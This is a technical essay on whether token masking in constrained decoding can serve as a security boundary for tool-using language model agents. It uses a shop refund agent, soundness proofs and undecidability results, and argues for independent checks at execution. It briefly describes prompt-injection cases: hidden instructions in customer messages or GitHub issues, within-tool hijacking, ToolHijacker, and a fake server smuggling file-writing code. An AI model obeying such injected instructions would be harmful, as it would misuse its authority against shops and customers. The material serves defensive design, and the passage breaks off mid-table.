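# Token masking as a security boundary for language models: its limits, and the case for independent checks at execution

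## What is a token mask, and why is it offered as a security control?

A token mask restricts which tokens a language model can emit at each step. Tokens are units of text, usually pieces of words, and any token the mask doesn't allow gets probability zero. Engineers first built masks so that models would produce valid JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. Now that language models issue refunds, query databases and edit code, some of the same engineers propose using masks to make forbidden actions impossible. Whether masks can do this depends on how the model produces the masked text and what other software does with it.

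### How a mask works

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, describe the cycle by which a model writes. The model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a sampler draws one token according to them. The new token joins the text and the cycle starts again. Softmax gives a token $i$ with score $z_i$ the probability

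$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A mask acts just before this calculation. It leaves the scores of permitted tokens alone and overwrites all the others with minus infinity. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, a forbidden token ends up with a probability of exactly zero, and the permitted tokens divide its share among themselves in proportion to what they already had. No amount of randomness in the sampler brings it back.

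*Improving Bash Generation in Small Language Models with Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, a paper by NVIDIA security researchers, gives the scores for one such step. A small model had to write a shell command that reads filenames from a list and deletes those files. It had just written the pipe symbol, which passes one program's output to the next. The top-scoring next token was a line break, at 17.30, which would have cut the command off halfway. The start of "xargs", the program the task called for, came second at 16.14. By the softmax formula, the line break was about 3.2 times as likely. The mask then removed the line break and every other token the grammar didn't allow, leaving 37. The start of "xargs" kept its score and now held over 99% of the remaining probability, with a tab second at 9.64. The mask helped the model towards a working command for deleting files, but the grammar has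 no rule about whether those files should be deleted.

The list of permitted tokens comes from a formal rule, either a grammar or a JSON schema. A JSON schema sets out the fields an object must have and the values they may take. Generating text under such a rule is called constrained decoding. A parser tracks the text so far and works out what the rule allows next, so the list changes at every step. Checking the whole vocabulary each time would be slow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to compute an index once per schema and look up the permitted tokens in it.

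For example, a field might hold a whole number of dollars up to 500. After the digits 49, the mask can allow any further digit, because 490 to 499 are all within the limit. After 50, the only digit it can allow is a zero. After 500, it allows no more digits, and the number has to end.

The security argument for masking rests on a distinction that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) draw in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*. Prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) change how probable a token is, whereas masking removes the token from the set the sampler can draw from. They write that any resulting guarantee concerns "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers". How far that guarantee extends has to be worked out formally.

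### From text to action

When a language model "issues a refund", it only writes text requesting one. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything on its own. The model writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names a function and supplies its arguments. The developer's code then runs the function, except for a few tools, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's servers. The software that receives the call and carries it out is called the executor.

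OpenAI's *Function calling* gives refunds for lost orders as one example of a tool and describes tool calling in five steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call. The application runs code with the call's arguments, sends the result back, and receives either a final answer or more calls. The arguments arrive as a JSON string, which the application must parse before using them.

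For a shop's refund agent, the tool might be `refund(order_id, amount, note)`, and the model's contribution would be a line like this:

`{"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 120, "note": "Arrived broken"}`

For tool calls, the mask is derived from the tool's schema. In the engine that Li and colleagues built, the model writes freely until it produces a tag that opens a tool call. The engine then applies the grammar for that tool's arguments and returns to free text once they are complete. A developer can therefore constrain the call tightly without constraining the text around it.

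There is a good commercial reason to mask tokens even if nobody is attacking. *Does your provider break your tool calls?*, by .txt, a company that sells masking software, uses error rates from the model marketplace OpenRouter for one week in November 2026. The same open model broke between 0.1% and 10% of its tool calls, depending on the provider. OpenAI has a "strict mode" that makes calls follow the schema, and recommends leaving it on.

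### What makes something a security boundary

Reliability and security are different standards. A security boundary is a point that an attacker cannot cross without permission, even when everything on the attacker's side misbehaves. The classic test for one comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a single computer. Anderson observed that existing defences mostly kept outsiders out but did little against a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write programs.

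Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach another program, a file or a device, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. The mechanism that implements it has to meet three demands:

1. It must be tamper-proof. If an attacker can alter the check, it protects nothing.
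2. The system must always invoke it. If the check stands aside for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same demands.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson equates this with being capable of proof.

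The report describes a Honeywell computer that failed as a real product. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but the machine suspended that confinement for most of the operating system's work, including work done on a user's behalf, which violated the second demand. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into it repeatedly. Anderson thought that even when a team of hired attackers fails to break into a system, its security remains unknown.

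In the same report, Anderson blamed the weakness of contemporary systems on designers who had planned only for accidents, so their controls guarded against errors and little else. Masks were similarly introduced to prevent malformed JSON. That is a reason to re-examine them before relying on them against an adversary, though it doesn't prove that they fail. Anderson also noted that a reference monitor depends on reliably identifying every user, as does a refund agent, since someone has to establish who is asking for the money.

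In Anderson's setting, the untrusted party was a person at a terminal. With a language model, the threat is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content the model reads are meant to redirect its actions. A customer's message might end with a line, perhaps in white type, telling the agent to refund a different order. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), notes that defences such as detectors and special training try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that, to the model, "there is only ever 'next token'". The agency thinks engineers may never fully eliminate the problem, and it recommends treating the model as a "confusable deputy", a system that others can persuade to misuse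 its authority. The variant that matters most for refunds is what *ToolFence* (2026) calls within-tool hijacking, in which the attacker chooses an argument passed to an allowed tool.

The security foundation OWASP ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks to language-model applications, which OWASP (2026) describes as the work of hundreds of experts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), it would not have made the top ten if the ranking had used recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams spend heavily on defending against it, so few clean exploits become public. This is plausible but hard to check. Whether or not it is right, designers should assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions. They should therefore treat the model as if an attacker controlled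 it, and limit what its output can reach.

The same assumption leads to defence in depth, the practice of stacking safeguards so that an attacker who beats one still faces another. NVIDIA recommends it for agents that write shell commands. It advises constraining the grammar, running the commands on an isolated machine, and measuring what the constraint changes. Its researchers say their grammar is not meant to prove accepted commands safe, and they describe constrained decoding as useful "only as one layer". Stacking helps to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons.

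### "Will not" and "cannot"

The company .txt makes a bolder claim for masks, writing in a case study for the JSON Schema (2025) website that constrained generation makes invalid outputs "impossible rather than merely detectable". Its founders published a paper in 2023 on making models follow a grammar without slowing them down, and released the code as Outlines, which .txt says people have downloaded more than 70 million times. Louf's *The control layer for AI* extends the company's claim from invalid outputs to unauthorised actions.

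Louf concedes that perfectly formed JSON can still describe an illegal discount. Most business systems, Louf argues, choose from a finite set of allowed decisions, such as who is eligible or which step comes next, but developers put those sets in prompts and hope the model follows them. The usual safeguard is a guardrail, which tests the model's output and has the model try again if it fails. Retries take time and money, and in Louf's view they give only a probabilistic "will not", while a mask gives "cannot" because it makes the tokens that would spell out the forbidden action unavailable. In Louf's words, the model's "possibility space" becomes "identical to its authorization space".

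Louf's first example is a $500 limit on refunds. A developer could write "please don't approve refunds over $500" in the prompt, but Louf would compile the limit into the decoder, so that the amount can only be a number from 0 to 500. In the second example, an employee asks for sales data. The system looks up the employee's role and builds a constraint for that one request, which restricts every query to the eastern region and excludes commands that delete data. The model cannot write a query that reads the western region's figures, however the employee phrases the request.

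In the third example, an agent reads a public GitHub issue in which an attacker has hidden instructions to fetch files from a private repository. At that point the agent has no tool for reading private repositories, and there is no valid reference to the repository for it to write, so the attack fails even though nothing detected it. Louf wants such constraints to depend on what has happened so far. A tool that fetches files would accept only file references that an earlier search returned, and a tool that commits a change to a file would require a passing test result for that file.

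This claim has some experimental support. Zhang and colleagues built a mask that updates as a program grows, so that the model can refer only to names that exist. In one step with a small model, an ordinary grammar allowed 32,451 first tokens, and the model named a storage buffer that the program had never declared. The updated mask allowed only declared buffers.

Louf would keep other protections, such as sandboxes, which confine an agent to restricted files and machines. Louf calls them "necessary" but not "sufficient", because they limit where an agent acts but not which valid-looking actions it attempts there. Louf says most real failures involve legitimate tools put to unintended uses, and cites ToolHijacker, an attack that steered GPT-4o's choice of tool with 96.7% success, and a flaw in GitHub's connector for AI agents through which malicious issues could leak private data. Both are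 evidence that the threat is real, but neither example includes a test of a mask against it.

Two parts of the argument are strong by Anderson's standard. The mask does not depend on the model behaving well, so it still applies when an injected instruction has taken full control of the model. The rule also becomes a document that a security team can read, version and compare between releases, which is the sort of inspection the third demand calls for. However, the contrast between "will not" and "cannot" is weaker than it sounds. A guardrail that is itself a language model gives only probabilistic assurance, but a line of ordinary code that rejects any amount above 500 is as deterministic as a mask, provided the executor cannot skip it. After a rejection, the model's next attempt may also fail, which takes more time but does not weaken the defence.

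ctrlaidel, in *Prompt Fuzzing is Pointless*, makes a similar case in stronger language: prompts bias the odds, whereas a grammar makes dangerous tokens impossible. The post's own demonstration complicates the claim. A fake server imitates OpenAI's interface and answers a sum with a call to a calculator tool, but the "expression" in the call is code that writes a file. A careless program runs it. The proposed cure is a grammar that admits only numbers, arithmetic signs, spaces and parentheses. As a mask, that grammar would have done nothing here, since an attacker's server has no reason to apply it. It stops the attack only if the receiving program tests the string for itself before running it, which ctrlaidel also recommends, along with treating all model output as untrusted input.

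### The refund agent and its five rules

For example, the refund agent answers customers' messages for an online shop, and its executor moves real money whenever it receives a valid `refund` call. The `note` is free text that the customer will see. OpenAI advises developers not to make a model fill in arguments that the application already knows. It gives a similar example in which the customer has already chosen the order from a menu, so the code should supply the `order_id`. Here the model has to supply it, because customers describe their purchases in their own words and may have several.

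The shop's policy, meaning its rules on which actions are allowed, for whom and under what conditions, has five parts:

1. A single refund is at most $500.
2. The order belongs to the customer who is asking.
3. The shop has not refunded the order before.
4. Refunds to one customer come to at most $500 per day.
5. The note reveals no other customer's data.

The first is Louf's own example. It is a rule about the text, because anyone looking at the call can see whether the amount is over the limit. The other four may not be rules about the text.

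## What does a correct mask guarantee?

The $500 limit, treated as a rule about the text, is the fairest test of what a mask can guarantee. If the mask is correct, every finished output satisfies the rule, whatever scores the model assigns to tokens. The proof takes a few lines, but it covers only finished outputs and only the rule as written.

### Completable prefixes

Let $R$ be a rule that is either true or false of any complete text, and let $w$ be what the model has written so far. The prefix $w$ is completable if at least one continuation $v$ turns it into text that obeys the rule:

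$$\text{completable}(w, R) \iff \exists v.\; R(wv)$$

The continuation may be empty, so a text that already obeys the rule is completable too. Under the $500 limit, 49 is completable and 501 is not. A correct mask admits a token $t$ after $w$ exactly when $wt$ is completable. It admits the end token, which a model emits to stop, exactly when $R(w)$ is true.

The proof is by induction on the number of tokens:

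1. Before the model writes anything, the text is empty. The empty text is completable as long as at least one text obeys $R$.
2. Suppose $w$ is completable and the model adds an ordinary token $t$. The mask admitted $t$, so $wt$ is completable by definition. The text therefore stays completable after every step.
3. Suppose the model adds the end token instead. The mask admitted it, so $R(w)$ is true. Every output that finishes with the end token obeys $R$.

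*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) gives essentially this argument. The argument requires no assumptions about the model's scores, so the guarantee still holds under a prompt injection.

The third step alone guarantees that finished output obeys the rule. The other two keep the model out of dead ends. A mask that tested only the end token would let the model write 700 and then leave it with no way to finish. With all three steps, if $w$ is completable but unfinished, the mask always allows a next token, because some valid continuation has a first character and a vocabulary that includes every single character has a token for it.

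### Soundness and completeness

A mask can err by allowing too much or by forbidding too much. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a framework for making models write programs that meet stated conditions, calls the test of completability a monitor. A monitor is sound if every prefix it accepts is completable, and complete if it accepts every completable prefix. The paper applies the same terms to constrained decoding as a whole, which is sound if every text it returns obeys the rule, and complete if every text that obeys the rule has some chance of being returned.

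In their example, the model has to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and has so far written `1+2`. The next token cannot be a plus sign, because that would finish the number 2, which is even. It can be another 2, because the model can still go on to write `1+221`, which is a valid answer. A monitor would be unsound if it accepted `1+2+`, and incomplete if it rejected `1+2` because the digit 2 is even.

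For security, soundness matters most. A mask that allows only zero-dollar refunds is sound for the $500 limit, but it is useless to a shop because it blocks every real refund. Other papers may use these terms differently. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) uses "soundness bugs" for cases where an engine masks valid tokens, which is incompleteness in ChopChop's terms.

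Nagy and colleagues also prove that decoding stays sound even with an unsound monitor, provided the algorithm tests the whole text against the rule before returning it. An unsound monitor then wastes time on dead ends, but the algorithm returns no forbidden text. For the $500 limit, that final test is a single comparison, and the proof does not require it to run inside the decoder.

### How software computes the mask

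The definition of completable covers infinitely many continuations, so no program can try them all, but for many rules it doesn't have to. A regular expression is a notation for text patterns; `[0-9]+`, for instance, means one or more digits. Software can convert any such expression into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads characters. Some states are accepting, which means a text that ends there obeys the rule. The current state holds everything about the text so far that affects what may follow.

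The software can also delete, in advance, every state that cannot reach an accepting state. A prefix can then be completed exactly when the automaton can read it without getting stuck, so the software only has to check whether the next step exists, without searching every possible continuation.

A fixed number of states is not enough for JSON, because objects can be nested to any depth and there is no limit on the number of open brackets to count. Rules like this are written as a context-free grammar. Its parser adds a stack, placing a marker on it for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. In a grammar for sums, for example, a closing bracket is valid after `(1` but not after `1`. Monitors for context-free grammars can be both sound and complete. Rules about a program's meaning need other machinery, such as a solver, and for some of these rules no monitor can be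 both sound and complete.

A further complication is that a model's tokens do not always match the units a grammar is built from, such as numbers, names and brackets. A token may hold only part of a unit, such as "tru", or it may span two. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) reports that the token "({" crosses from a function call into its argument.

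GreatGramma, the engine that Park and colleagues built, handles this with a table it computes before the model starts writing. A component called a lexer groups characters into units. For each state of the lexer and each token in the vocabulary, the table lists the sequences of units that the token could lead to. At each step, the parser works out which sequences it can accept, and the engine reads the table backwards to find the tokens that begin them. For example, suppose the model has written `1` in the grammar for sums:

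- The token "12" only makes the number longer, so the engine allows it.
- The token "+" completes the number and starts a plus sign. The parser accepts that sequence whatever is on the stack, so the engine can settle the matter in advance.
- The token ")" completes the number and closes a bracket. The engine has to look at the stack to see whether any bracket is open.

An engine has to do all this in milliseconds, for vocabularies that range from 128,000 tokens in Llama 3 to 262,000 in Gemma 3. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) combined every token's conditions into one classifier, so their engine examines the stack only once per step. It computed masks up to 700 times faster than earlier engines. Such optimisations make the code harder to get right, and real engines have gaps.

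Correct masks are possible, however. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, rewrote GreatGramma's checker in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies proofs. They proved that, after any completable prefix, the checker admits a token exactly when some further tokens lead to a valid output, and admits the end token exactly when the output is already valid. This is the definition of a correct mask, and theirs is the first such proof for a whole algorithm. The proof also exposed an error in the published version.

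### The refund limit, one token at a time

The whole numbers from 0 to 500, written without leading zeros, fit in one regular expression:

`0|[1-9][0-9]?|[1-4][0-9][0-9]|500`

The bars separate alternatives, the square brackets stand for one digit from a range, and the question mark makes a digit optional. The four alternatives cover 0, then 1 to 99, then 100 to 499, and finally 500. Suppose the vocabulary has just five tokens, "5", "50", "00", "0" and "1", plus the end token. A correct mask then works as follows:

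| Text so far | Tokens the mask allows | Tokens it forbids | Number allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | "5", "50", "0", "1" | "00", end | 4 |
| 1 | all five, end | none | 6 |
| 5 | "5", "00", "0", "1", end | "50" | 5 |
| 10, 11 or 15 | "5", "0", "1", end | "50", "00" | 4 |
| 50 | "0", end | "5", "50", "00", "1" | 2 |
| 0, 51, 55 or any three-digit number | end | all five | 1 |

After "5", the mask allows "00" but not "50", because 500 is within the limit and 550 is not. The model can write 50 as the single token "50" or as "5" followed by "0". The same row applies after either one, because the mask depends on the text and not on how the model divided it into tokens.

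In a real refund call, the amount sits inside a JSON object, so a comma ends the number and the end token comes later. Li, Rahili and Zhao point out that a pattern like `[0-9]+` can match digits forever. They add the symbols that may follow the number to the pattern, so the model's output determines where the number ends.

The guarantee applies to the expression as written, even if its author meant something else. If a developer writes `[0-9]{1,3}`, which matches one to three digits, a perfect mask will allow a refund of $999. The expression above has a milder mismatch, because it excludes `500.0` and `5e2`, which are also valid ways to write five hundred in JSON. That is harmless here, but the mask is complete only with respect to the expression.

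### Lists of names

Some rules list the permitted values, such as the names of available tools or a customer's order numbers. Suppose a customer has placed two orders, A-1042 and B-2077, and the tokenizer splits the numbers into "A-10" plus "42" and "B-20" plus "77".

The shortcut of masking each position separately can allow order numbers that are not on the list. If the first token has to be "A-10" or "B-20" and the second has to be "42" or "77", the mask allows four order numbers, including the unlisted A-1077 and B-2042. Either might be a real order that belongs to someone else. The problem grows with length. If two names differ at each of four positions, masking by position allows 16 combinations, 14 of them wrong.

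A prefix tree, or trie, avoids this by storing each name as a path from the root to a marked endpoint, with names that begin the same way sharing the start of their paths. After the model writes "A-10", the only continuation in the tree is "42", so the mask allows nothing else. The tree is a finite automaton without loops, so the same induction applies. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) uses such trees in systems that retrieve items by generating their identifiers, to stop the model from returning nonexistent or outdated items.

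In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) build the tree from characters rather than tokens, then calculate which tokens fit at each point. With the names `medical_billing`, `medical_coding` and `medical_records`, the token "medical" follows the shared path for seven characters, after which "_bill", "_cod" and "_rec" each lead into a different branch. The method excludes tokens that run past the end of a name. If one name is a prefix of another, as `get` is of `get_user`, the method allows either the end token or a continuation after `get`.

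Compiling a list of 10,000 names into a tree took under a tenth of a second, so a system could build a new tree for each request, but someone would still have to supply the correct list for each customer.

### When the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the mask acts at every step. If the mask misses a step, the model can emit a forbidden token, and the proof doesn't cover any text that follows it. The software doesn't always have to compute the mask beforehand, though. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) proves that, if the model always takes its top-scoring token, the system can let it write freely, find the first token that breaks the rule, and restart from there with the mask on. This produces the same output as masking every step. Nothing may act on the text until that check is done.

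At least one permitted token must also have a probability above zero, an assumption that *Constrained Decoding* (2026) states. Softmax by itself never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. But many samplers discard all but the most likely tokens before applying the mask, and if the mask then forbids all the remaining tokens, no token is left to sample.

The mapping from tokens to text must also be correct, because the mask filters token numbers while the rule applies to characters. Suppose the model has written 50, and the mask's table lists a token as "0" when it actually produces "00". The mask will allow the token as if the amount were 500, and the refund will become $5,000.

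The proof by Bhat and colleagues adds conditions specific to GreatGramma. Every character must be a token by itself, no token may be empty, and the lexer and parser must have no dead ends. There must also be a separator, such as a line break, that ends any unit and that the parser otherwise ignores. Python and YAML may not meet this last condition because spacing affects meaning in both. The team proved that a simple version of JSON meets all the conditions.

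Finally, generation has to finish with the end token. Every application limits how many tokens a model may write, and an output that hits the limit is only a completable prefix. A refund call might stop after `"amount": 50` when the model was about to write another zero. The mask also doesn't make the model finish, because the `note` can grow forever and still be completable at every step. According to *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026), most earlier work on constrained decoding ignores the length limit when defining reliability.

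In *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, Asadulaev (2026) found that only 3 of 90 JSON outputs from a small model were valid under tight token limits. Asadulaev then added a rule that allows a token only if a valid ending would still fit within the limit. To apply it, the engine calculates in advance the fewest tokens needed to finish from each state. With this rule, all 90 outputs were valid. For schemas that refer to themselves, such as trees of nested nodes, the number of valid outputs rose from 2 of 61 to 54.

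*Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* always keeps one verified ending in reserve. If the method in *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) cannot certify a valid ending within the budget, it reports this instead of returning an invalid output.

The budget rule keeps outputs valid by shortening them, which can change their content. In one of Asadulaev's tests, the model had to extract the details of an event. With 320 tokens, it listed three attendees. With 48, it listed one, named only "Dr.", and with 32, it left the venue and city blank and listed nobody. All three outputs followed the schema. In the same way, a refund agent that runs short of tokens could turn a $500 refund into a valid refund of $5. For an agent that moves money, discarding an unfinished call is safer than shortening it to fit the limit.

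### What the mask leaves to the model

A mask leaves the relative odds of the permitted tokens unchanged, so it does not help the model choose among them. Zhang and colleagues write that the model "may still choose the wrong legal candidate". An injected instruction that makes the model favour a $500 refund over a $40 one works as well as it would without the mask, if the mask permits both amounts.

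*Constrained Decoding* argues that masks can improve the meaning of answers as well as their form, because masking shifts probability from invalid outputs to valid ones. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' point. If some of a model's answers fail only because they are malformed, a mask that prevents those failures will raise the share of correct answers, but it gives the model no new information about which refund is justified.

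Masking can make an unlikely output common. Alpay and Senturk construct a case in which the only valid outputs are `a` and `ba`. The model starts with `a` 60% of the time and with `b` 40% of the time. After `a`, it stops in 10% of cases, and after `b`, it writes the required `a` in 1%. Without a mask, it produces `a` in 6% of runs and `ba` in 0.4%, so `ba` makes up about 6% of the valid outputs. With the mask, every run that starts with `b` has to end as `ba`, so its share rises to 40%. This happens because the mask allows any token that can lead to a valid ending, however unlikely the model was to write that ending. The probabilities are invented, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

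Zhang and colleagues measure how much choice a mask leaves by adding up the base-2 logarithm of the number of permitted tokens at each step:

$$\text{free bits} = \sum_t \log_2 |M_t|$$

Here $M_t$ is the set of tokens the mask allows at step $t$. A step with one allowed token adds zero bits, a step with two adds one bit, and each further doubling of the number of allowed tokens adds one more bit.

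The last column of the table gives the option counts for the refund limit. If the model writes "5", then "00", then the end token, it has 4, 5 and 1 options, or 2 + 2.32 + 0 = 4.32 bits. Without a mask it would have six options each time, or 7.75 bits. If it writes the same amount as "50" and then "0", the total is 3 bits, so the measure describes one run of the decoder, not the rule. For the two order numbers, masking by position leaves 2 bits, enough for four combinations, while the prefix tree leaves 1 bit, the choice between two orders.

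The measure counts options without accounting for their consequences. One bit could be the choice between two spellings of a colour, or between refunding the right customer and refunding a thief. The measure is still useful for finding the parts of a call that a mask barely restricts, which in the refund call is the `note`. With a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, each unrestricted token leaves about 18 bits, so three such tokens have more possible values than a 16-digit card number.

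## Which rules can a mask not enforce even in principle?

Enforcing a rule is harder with a mask than with a validator, a program that tests finished text. At every step, a mask must determine whether the text so far can still be completed in a way that satisfies the rule. Nagy and colleagues give an example from programming. A type checker would probably reject the finished expression `1 + myString`, which adds a number to a piece of text. But a mask has to allow it as a prefix, because the model may go on to write `.length`, and the length of a text is a number.

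Looking ahead like this takes little compute for rules that a finite automaton or a single context-free grammar can express. For some other rules, the validator is fast but no program can compute the mask.

### Easy to check, impossible to mask

The proof uses Turing machines, which are simplified computers with a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed list of instructions. A configuration is the tape's contents, the head's position and the machine's state at a given moment. A universal machine can run any program written on its tape. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no algorithm can tell, for every starting tape, whether a universal machine will ever halt.

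Now take the rule that a text must record a complete run of a universal machine, from some starting tape until it halts. The record lists the configurations in order and gives every second one backwards:

$$C_1 \,\#\, \overleftarrow{C_2} \,\#\, C_3 \,\#\, \overleftarrow{C_4} \,\#\, \cdots$$

Two context-free grammars together express this rule:

1. The first grammar requires $C_2$ to follow from $C_1$ in one step, $C_4$ from $C_3$, and so on. Its parser puts $C_1$ on the stack symbol by symbol, then takes the symbols off while it reads $C_2$. A stack returns its contents in reverse order, which is why the record gives $C_2$ backwards. One step of the machine changes only the cells around the head, so the parser can check the change as it reads.
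2. After that comparison the stack is empty, so the first grammar cannot also compare $C_2$ with $C_3$. The second grammar covers those pairs. It also requires $C_1$ to be a proper starting configuration and the last configuration to be a halted one.

A text satisfies both grammars exactly when it records a real run that halts. The validator checks a finished text by parsing it twice, which takes time proportional to the text's length.

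Suppose instead that the model has written only $C_1$ and the first separator. This prefix can be completed exactly when the machine halts when started from $C_1$. A program that computed the mask for this rule would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such program exists. Nagy and colleagues state more generally that looking ahead can be undecidable even when checking each finished program is decidable.

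A search can still confirm that a prefix is completable by trying continuations until one passes the validator. If none would pass, the search never ends, so it cannot confirm that the prefix is impossible to complete. This failure is the more serious one for a mask, which works by ruling tokens out.

Each of the two grammars has a perfect mask, so the proof also shows that masks do not combine safely in general. For example, one mask might allow the customer's orders, A-1042 and B-2077, while another allows the orders that have arrived back at the warehouse, A-1042 and B-3150. Both masks allow the model to start with "B-", but then the first allows only a 2 and the second only a 3. No forbidden order number gets through, but the agent cannot finish its call. For finite lists and regular expressions, software can prevent this by merging the two automata into one. The proof rules out any method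 that does this for every pair of context-free grammars.

Real systems limit the length of an output, which makes the number of possible continuations finite. A length limit solves the problem for the rule about machine runs, because the software can run the machine from $C_1$ until it halts or its record outgrows the limit. Other rules stay hard even when every output is short. JSON Schema, for example, allows conditions to be combined with "all of", "any of" and "not". A schema could describe an object with 300 true-or-false fields and a long list of conditions, each of which holds if at least one of three fields has a stated value. A validator only has to check a given object against each condition. Computing an exact mask requires determining, before the model writes anything, whether any object meets all the conditions. This is the Boolean satisfiability problem, for which no known algorithm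 is fast in every case, and here there are $2^{300}$ possible combinations of values.

Schemas can also refer to themselves to describe structures of any depth. Deciding whether such a schema permits any object at all takes exponential time in the worst case, whereas checking a given object against a schema with ordinary references takes only polynomial time. These limits don't affect a refund schema with three fields, but they matter to a developer who hopes to put a whole company's policy into one schema.

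### Withholding the end token

The best reply to this proof is that a mask can work without perfect lookahead. The decoder can allow every token it cannot rule out and withhold the end token until a validator has approved the whole text. Nagy and colleagues' result on final tests implies that this method is sound for any rule a validator can decide, including the rule about machine runs.

The drawback is that the model can write text that has no valid completion, as it does with 700 under the $500 limit. With the machine runs, the model might record one that never halts. Each new configuration would be correct, and the decoder could not distinguish this text from one that was about to finish.

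Backtracking helps with some dead ends. The algorithm in *ChopChop* keeps a list of unfinished prefixes and their probabilities, so it can abandon one and return to another. It reports failure only when the list is empty, which may never happen, so an application would stop it at some limit and discard the text.

If a monitor must be imperfect, there is a good argument for letting it accept doubtful prefixes. Nagy and colleagues prove that if the monitor never rejects a completable prefix, every valid answer stays at least as likely as it was without the constraint. Their proof covers top-k and top-p sampling, two common methods that draw only from the most likely tokens. The final test rejects whatever the monitor wrongly accepted. They take this approach to type safety in a subset of TypeScript, where no monitor can be both sound and complete.

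However, withholding the end token amounts to running a validator inside the decoder, after the text is complete and before anything uses it. The executor could run the same test with the same guarantee, and would also cover calls that reach it by another route. The advantage of testing in the decoder is convenience, since the model can continue or back up a little instead of starting again. Testing in either place doesn't help when no validator can decide the rule.

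### What a program will do

Some agents write whole programs instead of single tool calls. Suppose the shop lets its agent write a script for a batch of refunds, and the script must never refund more than $500 at once. No validator can decide whether every possible script obeys this rule. For any Turing machine, one can write a script that first simulates the machine and then refunds $10,000. That script breaks the rule exactly when the machine halts, which no algorithm can decide for every machine. Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises this to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none do. Withholding the end token until the script passes a test doesn't solve the problem, because no test is reliable for every script.

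In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider compare checks made before a program starts with monitors that operate while it runs. They show that checks before execution can enforce exactly the decidable properties. One such property is that a program halts within 100 steps. A program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time, so a checker can try every possible input. Whether a program ever halts is undecidable. A checker could accept only programs that halt within 100 steps, but it would then reject every program that halts later.

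A monitor can enforce a rule without predicting what the program will do. Hamlen and colleagues use the example of a program that must never write to a disk's boot sector, the area a computer reads when it starts up. Deciding in advance whether a program will write there is as hard as the halting problem, but a monitor can block the write when the program attempts it. In the same way, the shop's executor can compare each refund with the limit when the script requests it, however convoluted the script is.

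For rules about what a program does, a monitor can enforce more rules than a check beforehand can, but it may act only after some of the work is done. If the fortieth refund in a batch is too large, the shop has already paid the other 39. Hamlen and colleagues point out that a monitor may have to undo half-finished work, while a check beforehand finds the problem before anything has happened. A shop may find it worth rejecting a few harmless scripts to avoid having to recover refunds it has already paid.

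Designers can also restrict the language. Rice's theorem concerns languages that can express any program, and a weaker language may be easier to analyse. Li and colleagues at Netflix built a mask for sLua, a simplified and strictly typed version of the scripting language Lua, and used it to generate new mechanics for a video game. By restricting the language further and carefully designing the functions that scripts can call, they extended the mask's guarantee to run time, so that scripts finish and run without errors.

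A single tool call is the extreme case of this restriction, since it has no loops or branches. The $500 limit can be checked from the text only because the agent writes single calls. If the agent could write arbitrary scripts, whether a script obeys the limit would be undecidable in general.

### Masks backed by a solver

*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious attempt to mask program behaviour, tested on C programs. The mask enforces three rules: a program must not follow a null pointer (one that points to nothing), divide by zero, or use a variable before giving it a value. Whether a line breaks these rules depends on which values are possible at that point in the program. For instance, a program might request memory and store `16 / num` there. If the request fails, the pointer is null, and if `num` is zero, the division is undefined. The mask lets the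 model write the line that stores the result only after the program has ruled out both cases.

AGDecode turns the unfinished program into logical constraints, with placeholders for the parts the model hasn't written yet. It passes these to Z3, a program that solves such constraints, which looks for a completion that breaks none of the rules whichever path the program takes. In one test, the model asserted that the array `arr` was not null, then started to read from it with `arr[`. When the researchers deleted the assertion, the mask no longer allowed the bracket.

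For the evaluation, Maghera and colleagues adapted 77 tasks from a set of C++ programming problems and gave them to the model CodeLlama-13B at three levels of randomness. The solver had five seconds for each query:

| Solver's answer | Queries | Share | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valid completion | 5,051 | 43% | 0.001 to 0.002 seconds |
| Valid completion exists | 3,996 | 34% | 1.1 to 2.0 seconds |
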